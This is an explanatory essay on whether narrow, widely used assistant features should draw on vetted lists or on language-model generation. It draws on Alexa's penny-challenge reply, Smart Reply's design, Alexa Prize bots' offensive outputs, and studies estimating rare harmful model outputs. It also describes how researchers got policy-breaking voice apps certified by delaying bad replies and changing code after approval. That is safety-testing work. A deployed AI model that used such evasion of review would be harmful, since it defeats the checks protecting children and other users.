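# Curated Allowlists versus Open Generation for Narrow, High-Exposure Assistant Features

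## What is the choice, and why do a few features raise it?

A digital assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, or a chatbot such as ChatGPT, can answer with something that people wrote or checked beforehand, or with a passage it finds on the web. It can also use a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, to compose a reply on the spot. People ask for too many different things for anyone to prepare most answers in advance. But for a few features, such as jokes, party games, dares for bored children and perhaps the most common first-aid questions, a product team could realistically prepare every answer. The team can then restrict the feature to an allowlist, which is a list of the only content the assistant may use. (A blocklist excludes only what it lists.) Or the team can let a language model write the answers. A failure of Alexa's in December 2021, when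 the assistant used neither approach, shows what the choice involves.

### The penny challenge

In the week after Christmas, a ten-year-old girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, were stuck indoors in bad weather, doing physical challenges from a PE teacher on YouTube. The girl asked the family's Echo, the Amazon speaker that runs Alexa, to "tell me a challenge to do". The AI Incident Database's *Alexa Recommended Dangerous TikTok Challenge to Ten-Year-Old Girl* (2021) reproduces the reply from Livdahl's screenshot. Alexa gave a challenge from the website Our Community Now: push a phone charger about halfway into a socket, then "touch a penny to the exposed prongs". Metal across live prongs can give an electric shock or start a fire. The BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* quotes an English fire station manager's warning that "you can lose fingers, hands, arms".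 Livdahl shouted "No, Alexa, no!", and her daughter said she was too smart to do such a thing anyway.

The answer went wrong in three steps, each of which seems fairly reasonable by itself. Alexa had no answer to a request for a challenge. XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa’s web search results told a child to play* explained that Alexa runs a web search in such cases, so a child's request for a game went to a search engine as though she wanted information about challenges. TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt* identified the engine as Microsoft's Bing. The search then returned a January 2020 news article about a stunt on TikTok, which matched the words of the request fairly well because it described the stunt in a sentence that began "The challenge is simple". It is unclear why this article was selected, since other pages came first when XDA Developers put the same request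 to Bing.

Finally, Alexa stopped reading before it reached the page's warning. 9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge* traced the passage to a page headlined "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral 'Outlet Challenge' Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!" Right after the instructions, the writer had added a wry line about internet fame and then "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" The dangerous instructions therefore came from a warning to parents, and an editor who checked the site for bad advice would very likely have approved the page.

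Amazon told the BBC that it had acted as soon as it learned of the error and had updated Alexa to prevent such recommendations. CTV News' *Alexa error fixed after girl told to stick penny in socket* noted that the statement gave no details of the change. A slightly later version of the statement, in The Hill's *Amazon updates AI after Alexa tells 10-year-old to try ‘penny challenge’*, added a promise to keep improving the systems to help prevent similar responses. When journalists tried the request themselves, XDA Developers got a generic error message, and TechRadar got nothing dangerous or interesting. 9to5Mac got either a dictionary definition of "challenge" or a suggestion to open "Fortnite Challenge Roulette", a skill (Amazon's word for a third-party voice app, which the company reviews before users can reach it).

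Those replies are safe but useless to a bored ten-year-old. The PE teacher's video had served her better. It was in effect a short list of challenges that a competent adult had picked, and Amazon could have built such a list.

### Where an answer can come from

An intent is the kind of thing a user is asking for, however the user words it. For example, "tell me a challenge to do", "give me a dare" and "I'm bored, what can I try?" may all express one intent. Routing means deciding, from the detected intent, which part of the system answers, and the component that does this is the router. Routers sometimes get the intent wrong, which can undo careful work on the answers. Vetted content consists of answers that people wrote or checked before any user received them. Coverage is the share of requests for an intent that the vetted content can answer. When the vetted content has no answer, the system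 needs a fallback, such as declining, referring the user elsewhere, searching or generating an answer.

Web retrieval means finding a passage on the open web and reading or showing it as the answer. In open generation, a language model composes the answer freely, with or without safety training and filters. In 2021, Alexa had no coverage for the challenge intent and fell back on web retrieval.

Several designs fall between a script and a model that generates freely, and a team can rank them by how much it knows before release about what a user will hear.

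Fixed answers give the most control. People write or choose every item, and the software returns one, perhaps at random. The team knows every word in advance, and the worst a user can get is the worst item on the list or a decent item at a bad moment.

A model can also read the request and choose the best fit from a set of fixed answers. If a child with a leg in plaster asks for something to do, for example, the model picks a challenge that can be done sitting down. The wording is still fixed, but nobody has checked that this answer suits this request. A poor match does little harm when the answer is a joke, but it can do serious harm in first aid, where a correct passage about a choking adult is the wrong one for a choking baby.

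The next option is text that a model generates in advance and people check before release. Amazon did this in 2023 with a service for children, described in its *What is Explore with Alexa*. Until then, a child who asked about orcas might hear that the animal was "a cosmopolitan species" and the only surviving member of its genus. Amazon's engineers had a language model rewrite material from trusted sources, including the World Wildlife Fund, into tens of thousands of facts and trivia questions, and brought in children's writers to review the results. In the new version, orcas move through the sea "kind of like a submarine". Good e-Reader's *New Amazon Explore with Alexa feature aims at elevating kids learning* reprints remarks to TechCrunch by the product manager, Arjun Venkataswamy, who said his team used the model "to generate content at scale offline" instead of letting children interact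 with a live one. He also said that both humans and AI did the review, so it is unclear how many of the items a person read, and only those count as vetted content in the sense above.

With generation from approved sources, the model composes each answer live but may use only material from a source allowlist, a list of approved sites or documents. People have checked the sources but not the answer itself. A challenge feature that drew only on PE teachers' handbooks would never have retrieved the penny stunt. But the penny passage came from an unobjectionable article, and approving an article does not determine which parts of it the model will use.

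Open generation with filters gives the least control of the five. The model writes from what it learned in training, and the team influences what it writes by choosing the training data, training it to avoid harmful replies, and adding software that blocks some requests and answers. Amazon's *What is Create with Alexa*, about a tool that makes up stories with children, mentions both curated training data and content filters. ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids* describes a reviewer's test of a later, more general version. When asked a sensitive question, the children's Alexa changed the subject, while the adult version gave a detailed and medically accurate explanation. The children's Alexa also made up a story on request about a blue rabbit and a boy named Noah, which the reviewer found charming. The plainest argument for letting the model write is that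 it can produce stories like this one, which no list would contain.

Alexa in 2021 fit none of the five designs. Nobody at Amazon had checked the passage, and no part of the system evaluated its meaning. A language model given the whole article would at least have received the warning too. The penny challenge is therefore evidence against unchecked web retrieval, but it does not by itself show that vetted content is better than a modern model. Which is better depends on the feature and on how sure a team can be about text that nobody has read.

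### Narrow features and exposed ones

A feature is narrow when it serves few intents and the requests resemble one another. "Tell me a joke" is about as narrow as a request can be, because people use nearly the same words every time and almost any good joke will do. Whether an answer can be reused matters as much as whether the requests are similar. Requests for help with a letter to a landlord may also come in familiar words, but a letter written for one tenant won't suit another. Medical questions fall in between. The same advice on cooling a burn suits nearly everyone, while whether two drugs can be taken together depends on the drugs and the patient.

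Exposure is how many people receive a feature's answers, how vulnerable they are, and how likely they are to act on what they hear. The numbers for a successful assistant are very large. Amazon (2026) reports that its new Alexa has hundreds of millions of users, who talk to it two to three times more. Telecompaper's *Amazon launches AI-powered virtual assistant Alexa+ in India* reports more than 9 billion interactions with Alexa a year in India alone, which is about 25 million a day. When Amazon launched its animal facts in 2023, children were asking Alexa over 25 million questions a month, and the company singled out requests for jokes, among other things.

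Children add to exposure in a second way. They find it very hard to separate a human-sounding voice from a machine that may be incapable of a real emotional bond, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*. The article summarises work by Kurian, who wrote a 2024 paper on child-safe AI. A suggestion from such a voice probably carries some of the weight of a suggestion from a person. A team also cannot assume that children will use only the products meant for them. Alexa's children's mode is optional, and ConnectSafely noted that Alexa treats the user as an adult outside that mode.

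Exposure also depends on the form of the answer. A page of search results shows a headline, the site's name and several alternatives, and the headline of the penny article would have been enough to put most readers off. A smart speaker reads out one passage and stops. Content matters too, because a challenge, like medical advice, is an instruction to do something with one's body, while a joke requires no action. Challenges are therefore much more exposed than jokes, although the two are about equally narrow.

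### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a team tests an open-generation feature by collecting n answers and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact form in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n once n is larger than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators rely on it when a worrying side effect has not appeared in a trial. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

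A feature that gives ten million answers a day would be very popular, though that is still less than half the number of daily interactions Alexa has in India.

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

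To show fewer than one failure a day, the team needs about 30 million tests without a failure. At ten seconds an answer, reading them would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about forty people. One person can read a list of 500 jokes, at a minute each, in a little over a working day. Reading the whole list also leaves no sampling error, because every item has been checked. *Missing data as data* illustrates the value of wider coverage with a town where hearing of no burglaries from 99% of the people is better evidence that there were none than hearing the same from 10%. The reader's judgement can still fail, and an item that was right when checked can go out of date.

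Thirty million is also the optimistic figure, because one failure anywhere in the run raises the requirement to about 47 million. In practice a team would have software grade the answers, and the result would depend on how many failures the software catches. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same question about any report of zero events, which is how thoroughly someone looked for them. A grader that catches half of the failures doubles the number of tests required. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup, so if a tenth of the test requests resemble children's requests, the bound for children is ten times looser. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the team changes the model.

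Experiments have found rare failures of this kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 openly harmful requests, such as one for an email to trick people out of their banking details. On a single try, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These percentages shouldn't be applied to a joke feature, because the study used openly harmful requests and large companies run far stronger models. But a model can pass a test of ordinary size on a given request and still occasionally fail on it.

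The same researchers have found a way to measure such failures with fewer samples, which helps the case for open generation. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves often, sample from the altered model, and weight each sample by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. The estimates agreed with brute-force counting but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The researchers also found that a harmless rewording of a request could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so testing one phrasing is poor evidence of how the model handles the same intent in other words.

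Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate the probability that each test request triggers the bad behaviour, then fit a line to the ten highest values to project how the worst case grows with the number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse cases. The method worked across up to three orders of magnitude, so in principle 30,000 test requests could forecast the risk at 30 million. But a factor of ten is a wide margin when the target is one failure a day, and forecasts for the single riskiest request were too low about a third of the time. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones. A narrow feature meets that assumption better than a general chatbot does, so its narrowness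 makes a generator easier to test as well as making a vetted list feasible.

How much testing a team needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. Few companies would run 30 million tests to avoid one tasteless joke in ten million responses, because the result would be a complaint to customer service. The same failure rate is more serious when the response is a penny challenge, which may put a child in hospital.

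A single bad entry in an allowlist can reach many users. If an assistant draws at random from 500 jokes ten million times a day, it tells each joke about 20,000 times, including any offensive one the reviewer missed. That is a failure rate of 1 in 500, no better than the rate that 1,500 clean tests would guarantee for a generator. But the allowlist is much easier to repair, because the complaints all concern the same words and deleting the joke stops anyone from hearing it again. After the penny challenge, Amazon had no such item to delete. It had to change how Alexa handled a request, and for a while users got an error message or a definition.

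## How did earlier dialogue systems limit what they could say?

For roughly fifty years, chatbots mainly used text that people had written in advance. At first this was because no program could compose a sensible reply to an arbitrary sentence, and it had little to do with safety. By 2016 neural networks could write passable short replies, and companies with millions of users had to decide how much to use them.

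### Hand-written patterns

The best-known early chatbot is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the early 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program scans a typed sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and tries the patterns that its script attaches to that word. One pattern matches sentences in which "you" is followed later by "me", and its rule reuses the words between them. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

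A script like ELIZA's limits the program less than it seems to. The author writes sentence templates and the program fills them with the user's words, so someone who types "It seems that you want to poison me" gets a reply that repeats the word "poison". Although the author wrote ELIZA's templates by hand, nobody checked the finished replies before users saw them.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because it is one of the few in which a speaker can know almost nothing about the world. A therapist who hears about a long boat ride can say "Tell me about boats", and the patient will assume there is a reason for asking. The script was separate from the program, so people could write new ones, and by 1966 there were versions in Welsh and German. Scripts also make behaviour repeatable. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) got the original code running again with the 1966 script and reproduced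 Weizenbaum's published conversation with only two differences.

Richard Wallace's ALICE, released in 1995, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* (2009), Wallace counts about 41,000 pattern-and-reply pairs, compared with about 200 in ELIZA, and credits more than 500 volunteers. ALICE won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-seeming program, in 2000 and 2001. To improve ALICE, the software logged each input that had no complete match, and a person wrote replies to the most common ones first. Any team with a vetted list could copy this routine.

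That order made sense because a few questions came up constantly and many came up rarely. If people asked a million different questions, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank, the 200 most common would make up about 41% of everything asked and the 41,000 most common about 78%, so writing about 200 times as many replies would not quite double the coverage. ALICE's patterns did better than this because one pattern can match many wordings, but a general chatbot still runs into many rare questions. Wallace wrote noncommittal default replies for those questions and compared the replies to a politician's answers. When asked whether President Clinton should be impeached, for example, ALICE answered that it depended on what one meant by "thinking".

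Wallace also considered letting the program learn its replies from the public but decided against it. Many visitors deliberately fed it false information, so someone would still have to sort good material from bad.

Commercial voice assistants kept this division of labour. Apple, Microsoft and Google employed writers for their assistants' small talk. In *'Kill your foster parents': Amazon's Alexa talks murder, sex in AI experiment*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that human editors at Amazon wrote many of Alexa's answers, including scripts for popular questions such as "What is the meaning of life?" Alexa used machine learning to interpret what the user said before giving one of these scripted answers.

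### Smart Reply: a network that may only choose

Google's Smart Reply is the clearest example of a system that could generate text but was used only to select from a fixed list. It offered three short replies under a message in Inbox, a Gmail app, and the user could send one with a tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach et al., 2016) describes a network trained on 238 million messages, about 85 million of which had replies, that could produce a response to any text.

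Kannan and colleagues built a set of permitted replies, which they call R, before any user saw a suggestion, because a reply that people often send may still be a bad one to suggest. Their examples include "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". A restricted vocabulary would have stopped swearing and spelling mistakes, but people can be offensive in ordinary words.

The team started with the few million sentences that people sent most often, with identifying details removed. A parser cut each one down to its core, so that variants such as "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" could count as the same message. The team then chose 100 meanings by hand, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and labelled three to five example sentences for each. Software linked every sentence to the words and short phrases in it, which connected sentences that shared them,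 and spread the labels along these links. The calculation balanced three requirements: the hand-labelled examples should keep their labels, linked sentences should get similar ones, and a sentence with little evidence either way should stay close to an even spread across all the meanings. After five rounds, the software took 100 sentences that still had no label, treated each as a possible new meaning, and spread the labels again. It repeated this until nothing changed, and found up to five times as many clusters of meaning as the team had started with.

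Kannan and colleagues then had human raters judge whether the top sentences in each cluster belonged there. This tested meaning more than taste, since "thanks hon!" is a way of saying thanks. *EnronSR* (Shay, Davidson and Grinberg, 2024) describes several further steps in which people checked that replies were appropriate. Whatever the exact procedure, human review gives less assurance that a reply is appropriate if the reviewers were asked about something else.

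When a message arrives, the network scores replies. It is an LSTM, a kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. Given a message o, the probability of a reply r with m words is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the message and on the words before it:

P(r | o) = P(r₁ | o) × P(r₂ | o, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | o, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

Smart Reply searches for the r in R that makes this product largest. Scoring every permitted reply would take too long, so the engineers arranged R as a tree in which replies with the same opening words share a branch. For example, "Sure, I'll be there" and "Sure, I can" share a branch for "Sure" and then split. The search moves down the tree one word at a time and keeps only the most probable partial replies at each step, usually 10 to 30 of them. Even if the network gives a high probability to a word, the search cannot choose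 it unless a permitted reply has that word at that point. The search therefore cannot produce a reply outside R, whereas a filter on finished text only makes bad replies less likely.

The method also needed little computation. The amount depends on the length of the replies and the number of partial replies the search keeps, and hardly at all on the size of R, so Google could add replies without slowing the system. The search picked the same reply as scoring every reply in R would have 93% of the time when it kept 16 partial replies, and 99% of the time when it kept 128.

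Kannan and colleagues give the example of the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" The network initially ranked "Yes, I'll be there", "Yes, I will be there" and "I'll be there" highest, with "Yes!" in tenth place. A small penalty on replies that would suit almost any message pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten and raised "Sure, I'll be there" to first. The system then went down the list and skipped any reply from a cluster it had already used. This still left no way to refuse. Because the network strongly favoured positive answers, the engineers added another rule. If the top two suggestions included a yes and none of the top three was a no, the system searched again among only the negative replies and put the best one third. The user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The first two both mean yes, so the clustering had evidently put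 them under different meanings.

A smaller, faster network first decided whether to suggest any replies, and it let through about 11% of messages. It was trained on records of which emails people answered on their phones, and it used the words of the message along with facts such as whether the sender was in the recipient's address book. It was meant to hold back suggestions for newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. The messages it held back got no suggestions. That works in email, where the user can always type a reply, but a smart speaker has to say something when a child asks it for a challenge.

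Smart Reply helped to write 10% of all mobile replies in Inbox. In a day it offered about 12,900 different suggestions from 376 clusters, and people used 4,115 of them, so five or ten stock answers would have been far too few. In a test on messages whose real reply was on the system's list of allowed replies, the network ranked that reply in the top ten 48% of the time, compared with 32% for ranking by popularity alone. Clicks fell by about 7.5% when the system did not vary its suggestions.

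These results apply only partly to a voice assistant. Short email replies are highly reusable, and the user reads three suggestions before sending one. An unsuitable suggestion usually causes only brief irritation, so Kannan and colleagues could reasonably prefer to suggest slightly too often. With a smart speaker, nobody checks the answer before the user hears it.

### What a generator did better

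A study by Shay and colleagues shows the drawbacks of the fixed list. In May 2022, they recreated the accounts of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public, and sent them 34,626 of the original messages through Gmail. Smart Reply offered nothing for 64% of the emails that the real employees had answered, and 60% of the emails for which it did make suggestions had gone unanswered. Its suggestions averaged 3 words, compared with 10 for the first sentence of a human reply, and 81% of the suggestions were positive in tone. When one employee had answered an email with "I do not want my name in the article", Smart Reply suggested "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me." All three are harmless as text, but any of them would have told the sender the opposite of what the employee meant.

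Shay and colleagues then gave the emails with human replies to a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with a one-line instruction to write a response. GPT-3's opening sentences were nearly as long as the human ones and less consistently cheerful than Smart Reply's suggestions. To compare meanings, they converted each reply into a list of numbers and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-3's replies scored 0.309 against the human ones and Smart Reply's scored 0.252, even though the comparison used the closest of Smart Reply's three suggestions.

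Both scores are low, and similarity to what an Enron employee wrote is only a rough measure of a good reply. Still, GPT-3 had no special training for email, and current models are far more capable. Shay and colleagues caution that Smart Reply chooses from a finite set of checked replies, while GPT-3 can produce any text. GPT-3's replies were closer to the human ones, but the experiment did not measure how many were harmful.

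### The Alexa Prize

Amazon tested much looser designs on its own customers. In September 2016 it announced the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots, called socialbots, to talk about popular subjects for up to 20 minutes. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes the first round. From May 2017, anyone who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of 15 bots at random, without learning which, and could rate the conversation from one to five. The public talked to them for more than 40,000 hours that year.

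Almost every team used more than one way of answering. Most took their scripted replies from ELIZA-style rules or from AIML, the language Wallace designed for ALICE. Other modules retrieved passages from news sites, Wikipedia or Reddit, and some teams added neural networks that wrote replies. The teams combined these in two main ways. Some bots tried the scripted rules first, and searched for or generated a reply only when no rule matched. In others, every module proposed a reply and a ranker chose among them. The difference matters for safety because a script can't guarantee what the user will hear if its replies compete with generated text.

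Ratings for the three finalists rose from 2.77 to 3.45 over the 2017 competition. Ram and colleagues found that attention to the user's experience of the conversation took the least effort and brought the largest gains, and that teams that neglected it to concentrate on the science were not among the top performers. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) links two jumps in the length of the 2017 conversations to games and quizzes that teams had added to get better ratings. Amazon made them remove the games because it wanted research on open conversation. For a team that only wants satisfied users, this is mildly encouraging evidence for narrow features.

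The second round, in 2018, produced the most direct evidence on scripts. The team behind Alana, the entry from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland, removed its response modules and compared the ratings. Removing the rule-based module, named after ELIZA, had the largest effect. Khatri and colleagues explain that users rewarded the coherent answers that rules and retrieval gave, but that these answers broke down as conversations wandered and often bored returning users. The test compared rules with the poor generators of 2018, so it is weak evidence of how a script would do against a current model.

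By 2021 the generators had improved, and the University at Buffalo's bot, Proto, divided the work more evenly between scripts and neural generators. According to *Proto* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2021), scripts handled greetings, introductions, complaints, and conversations about jokes, films, food and video games. They also handled commands meant for the ordinary Alexa, such as playing music, and replies to profanity and sensitive requests, after which the bot changed the subject. Neural generators took most other subjects and answered users' questions. If someone asked an unexpected question during a scripted conversation, Proto could add a generated answer to the scripted line or replace the line altogether.

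Proto's generators could produce false replies, so their output had to be checked. In a conversation about table tennis, one candidate reply said that the game "was invented by a man named Roger Federer". The rankers did not select it, and Saha and colleagues also checked candidates for contradictions with what Proto had said in its last two turns. Scripts avoided some of this risk, but users could easily spot hand-written templates, which made them doubt that the bot understood them. Scripts could also become dated. Ratings for an opening conversation about Covid-19 were steady early in 2021 but fell as the pandemic eased in the United States and people grew tired of the subject. The team withdrew the script, though nothing in it had become false.

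Proto's weekly average rating rose from between 3.15 and 3.23 at the start to between 3.32 and 3.52 in the semifinals. The team added generators in that period, but it also improved the ranking and made the bot easier to steer, so the generators alone don't explain the increase. Saha and colleagues estimated how a conversation's rating varied with the number of turns each module supplied. Ratings tended to be higher with more turns from the main scripted engine, two of the generators, and a module that combined generated replies with prepared questions. They tended to be lower with more turns from two other generators, the question-answering service, which gave long passages from Wikipedia, and the scripted module for changing the subject. Some of this reflects when a module was used, since a bot changes the subject most often when the user is already bored. On this evidence, users cared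 about how well a module did its job and not much about whether a person had written the words.

### A Reddit post read aloud

In 2017 one of the competition's bots told an Alexa customer, "Kill your foster parents." In a review on Amazon's website, the customer called it "a whole new level of creepy". The incident became public in December 2018, when Dastin reported that, according to people familiar with Amazon's investigation, the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context. Alexa made much the same mistake with the penny challenge in 2021.

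Alana began giving nasty replies after its team trained it on Reddit comments. The team added guardrails to keep it off risky subjects, but it then recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer. The entry was presumably accurate, and most people would consider Wikipedia a respectable source, but the subject was still risky.

Amazon declined to discuss particular incidents with Reuters but said such cases were "quite rare", given that millions of customers had talked to the bots. In a longer statement to VICE News, quoted in *Amazon's Alexa told someone to kill your foster parents*, it said that teams trained their models partly on changing material from the internet, and that a bot "may accidentally ingest or learn from something inappropriate". Dastin also reports that the three finalists held 1.7 million conversations from August to November 2018, but the incident happened the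 year before, so we can't use that figure to calculate a failure rate.

Amazon scanned the teams' conversations for offensive replies, shut down bots that produced them, and in 2017 kept each one offline for at least six hours. But the filters of the time were uneven. Among the classifiers that Ram and colleagues tested, the best for profanity caught 90% of cases and the best for insults caught 40%. Khatri and colleagues showed why a blocklist of words was inadequate. Theirs had about 800 entries, and adding words such as "ugly" and "devil" caused false alarms, while leaving them out let offensive remarks through. A classifier trained on 20 million forum comments was 96% accurate on Alexa Prize conversations, compared with 81% for the blocklist. It was also the only one of the five methods they compared to flag "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told", which contains no offensive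 words but could upset a child.

Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, told Reuters that Amazon could not anticipate every problem, partly because sensitivities change, and that "we are mostly reacting at this stage". In another incident, a bot used the word "deeper" in a description of sex. Someone familiar with that incident thought it almost impossible for machine learning to catch a word that was vulgar only in context. That judgement is now out of date, because current language models handle context well, and a filter built on one would very probably catch both the description and the foster-parents line.

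### After the scripts

The same progress has removed the main practical reason for writing scripts. ELIZA needed the role of a therapist to excuse how little it knew, and ALICE needed hundreds of volunteers to reach 41,000 replies. A current language model answers almost any request fluently, in the user's own terms, and can sustain a conversation that would have exhausted Proto's scripts in minutes. Scripting most of a general assistant would now cost a great deal of money and make the assistant worse.

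The safety reason is narrower and still applies. Better models and filters reduce the chance of a terrible answer, in some cases to a level that a company may sensibly accept, but they do not provide certainty about everything the system could say. Google got that certainty from its tree of permitted replies. In exchange, it accepted stiff, overly cheerful suggestions, and no suggestions at all for nearly nine messages in ten. Google made this trade when it already had a network that could write its own replies. A team with a far better model can do the same for the few requests where it would rather know every answer in advance.

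## Did certifying voice apps keep bad content out?

Google could limit Smart Reply to approved replies because it controlled both the list and the software that searched it. A company gives up part of that control when it lets outside developers build features for its assistant. By 2020 Amazon's Alexa store had more than 100,000 skills, many of them very narrow, such as animal facts, stories for children, trivia quizzes and "yo mama" jokes. Google had a smaller store of apps it called actions. Both companies relied on certification, a review that each app had to pass before the public could use it.

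### How a skill won approval

*Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, a 2020 study by Cheng, Wilson and colleagues at Clemson University, describes how Amazon certified Alexa skills. A skill's front end listed the intents it handled, with sample phrases for each and "slots" for details such as a name or a city. The back end, the code that decided what to reply, ran on a server the developer controlled. The developer submitted the front end, a description for the store, and a form with questions such as whether the skill collected personal information or targeted children under 13. The submission did not include the back-end code, so Amazon could check the replies only by talking to the skill.

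Amazon's *Certification Requirements* cover policy, security, functionality and the voice interface. At the time of the Clemson study, the policies had 14 sections on content and seven requirements on privacy. They banned hate speech, false medical claims and instructions for making weapons, among other things. The rules for children's skills were stricter. These skills could not advertise, collect personal information or include anything unsuitable for all ages. Amazon told developers that its rules on advertising, purchases and personal data were "strictly enforced".

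Once a skill passed review and went live, the developer still controlled its back end and could change the code without another review. Amazon also offered to host the code, which it locked during the review and unlocked afterwards.

### The Clemson experiment

From April 2019 to July 2020, Cheng and colleagues wrote apps that deliberately broke the rules and submitted them to both companies. Each app broke one of 55 rules, and five security researchers confirmed the violation. The violations ranged from advertising and missing health disclaimers to hateful remarks and dangerous instructions. Most were easy to spot. Some apps gave a single fact and then stopped, while others opened a children's story by asking for personal information. Cheng's team put a spoken warning before the worst content and removed that content once an app had passed certification.

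| Apps that broke a rule | Submitted | Certified in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 skills at the first submission. It rejected the other 41, citing privacy rules for 32 and interface faults for nine. The researchers then delayed the offending reply until a user had opened the skill several times. With that change, 38 of the 41 passed at the second attempt, and the last three passed later. Google never approved 233 of the 381 actions, even after the researchers delayed the replies in the same way.

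The 100% figure shows what a persistent rule-breaker could achieve. A careless developer's success rate would have been closer to the 82% for first submissions. The 234 skills were not independent trials, because the researchers reused templates and resubmitted some skills to see whether the decision would change. The comparison may also slightly overstate how well Google screened content, since Google rejected some actions because the spoken warning made them look like unfinished tests. Still, Google rejected three-quarters of the children's actions, while Amazon eventually approved every children's skill.

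### Why the reviewers missed so much

Reviewers normally heard fewer than three replies from a skill. Suppose a skill picks at random from 20 jokes, one of which is vile. A reviewer who hears two different jokes has a one in ten chance of hearing the vile one, but a reviewer who reads the list of all 20 will see it.

Branching conversations are harder still to check. Seymour, Coté and Such point out in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) that some replies come up only after the user has said the right things in the right order. A taxi skill, for example, may need an address before it can take an order. A skill that offers three choices at each of five turns has 243 possible conversations, and a reviewer without the code can't tell how many there are. Software can try more of them, but it has to understand each reply and answer it sensibly.

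Some of the certified skills in the Clemson study broke a rule in their first reply, so branching doesn't explain the results. Cheng and colleagues blame inconsistent checking and too much trust in developers. Amazon rejected one skill twice for hate speech, first because no skill may contain it and then because children's skills may not, before approving it with the same content. VPA Sec Lab's *Experiment Results*, on the project's website, describes two skills that told identical stories. Amazon accepted one and rejected the other as too violent for children. When the researchers submitted 20 skills from one account in ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, all 20 passed that day.

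Amazon relied heavily on the developer's answers on the submission form. It rejected a skill if the developer admitted to a violation, but the skill would very probably pass if the developer denied it. Reviewers or their software entered full names while testing one children's skill, and Amazon still certified it, though the researchers found those names in the skill's database.

Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, found some logic in this leniency. Their test skill failed when it asked for a phone number it didn't need, but skills passed when the request suited their purpose, such as a game that asked for the player's name and then used it in a greeting. That rule is reasonable for adults, but Amazon's written policy prohibited children's skills from collecting any personal information.

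Even a perfect review would not have caught changes made to the code after approval. Cheng and colleagues got a children's skill certified that asked for a first name, then changed it to ask for more, testing the new version only among themselves. Seymour and colleagues say such silent changes are "effectively making certification voluntary". Le and colleagues found that Amazon rechecked recently certified skills from time to time and removed those that misbehaved, but it did not notice when the researchers' own test skills changed their behaviour after approval.

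### What was in the stores

In July 2020 the Alexa store listed 3,401 children's skills, and Cheng and colleagues tested 755 of them by hand to see how many bad ones had got in. They chose skills that had a privacy policy, which suggested that the skill collected data, or a rating below three stars. Of the 755, 31 broke the rules and another 34 did not work. These figures can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole store, because the researchers picked the more suspicious skills. Of the 31, 18 seemed to collect personal data, nine advertised or sent children outside Alexa, and four asked for good ratings. Software also screened the replies for violent and illegal content, but none of the 31 was listed for either. Google had only 114 children's actions, one of which asked for the user's name, and it removed that action when the researchers reported it.

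Young, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *SkillDetective*, used software to test 54,055 Alexa skills and 5,583 Google actions. The software typed the sample phrases from a skill's store page into Amazon's simulator. When the skill asked a question, the software classified it and chose an answer. It also recorded the answers it hadn't tried, so that it could restart the skill and try them later. It checked text, audio and images against 52 rules, and found that 6,079 Alexa skills, about 11%, potentially broke at least one.

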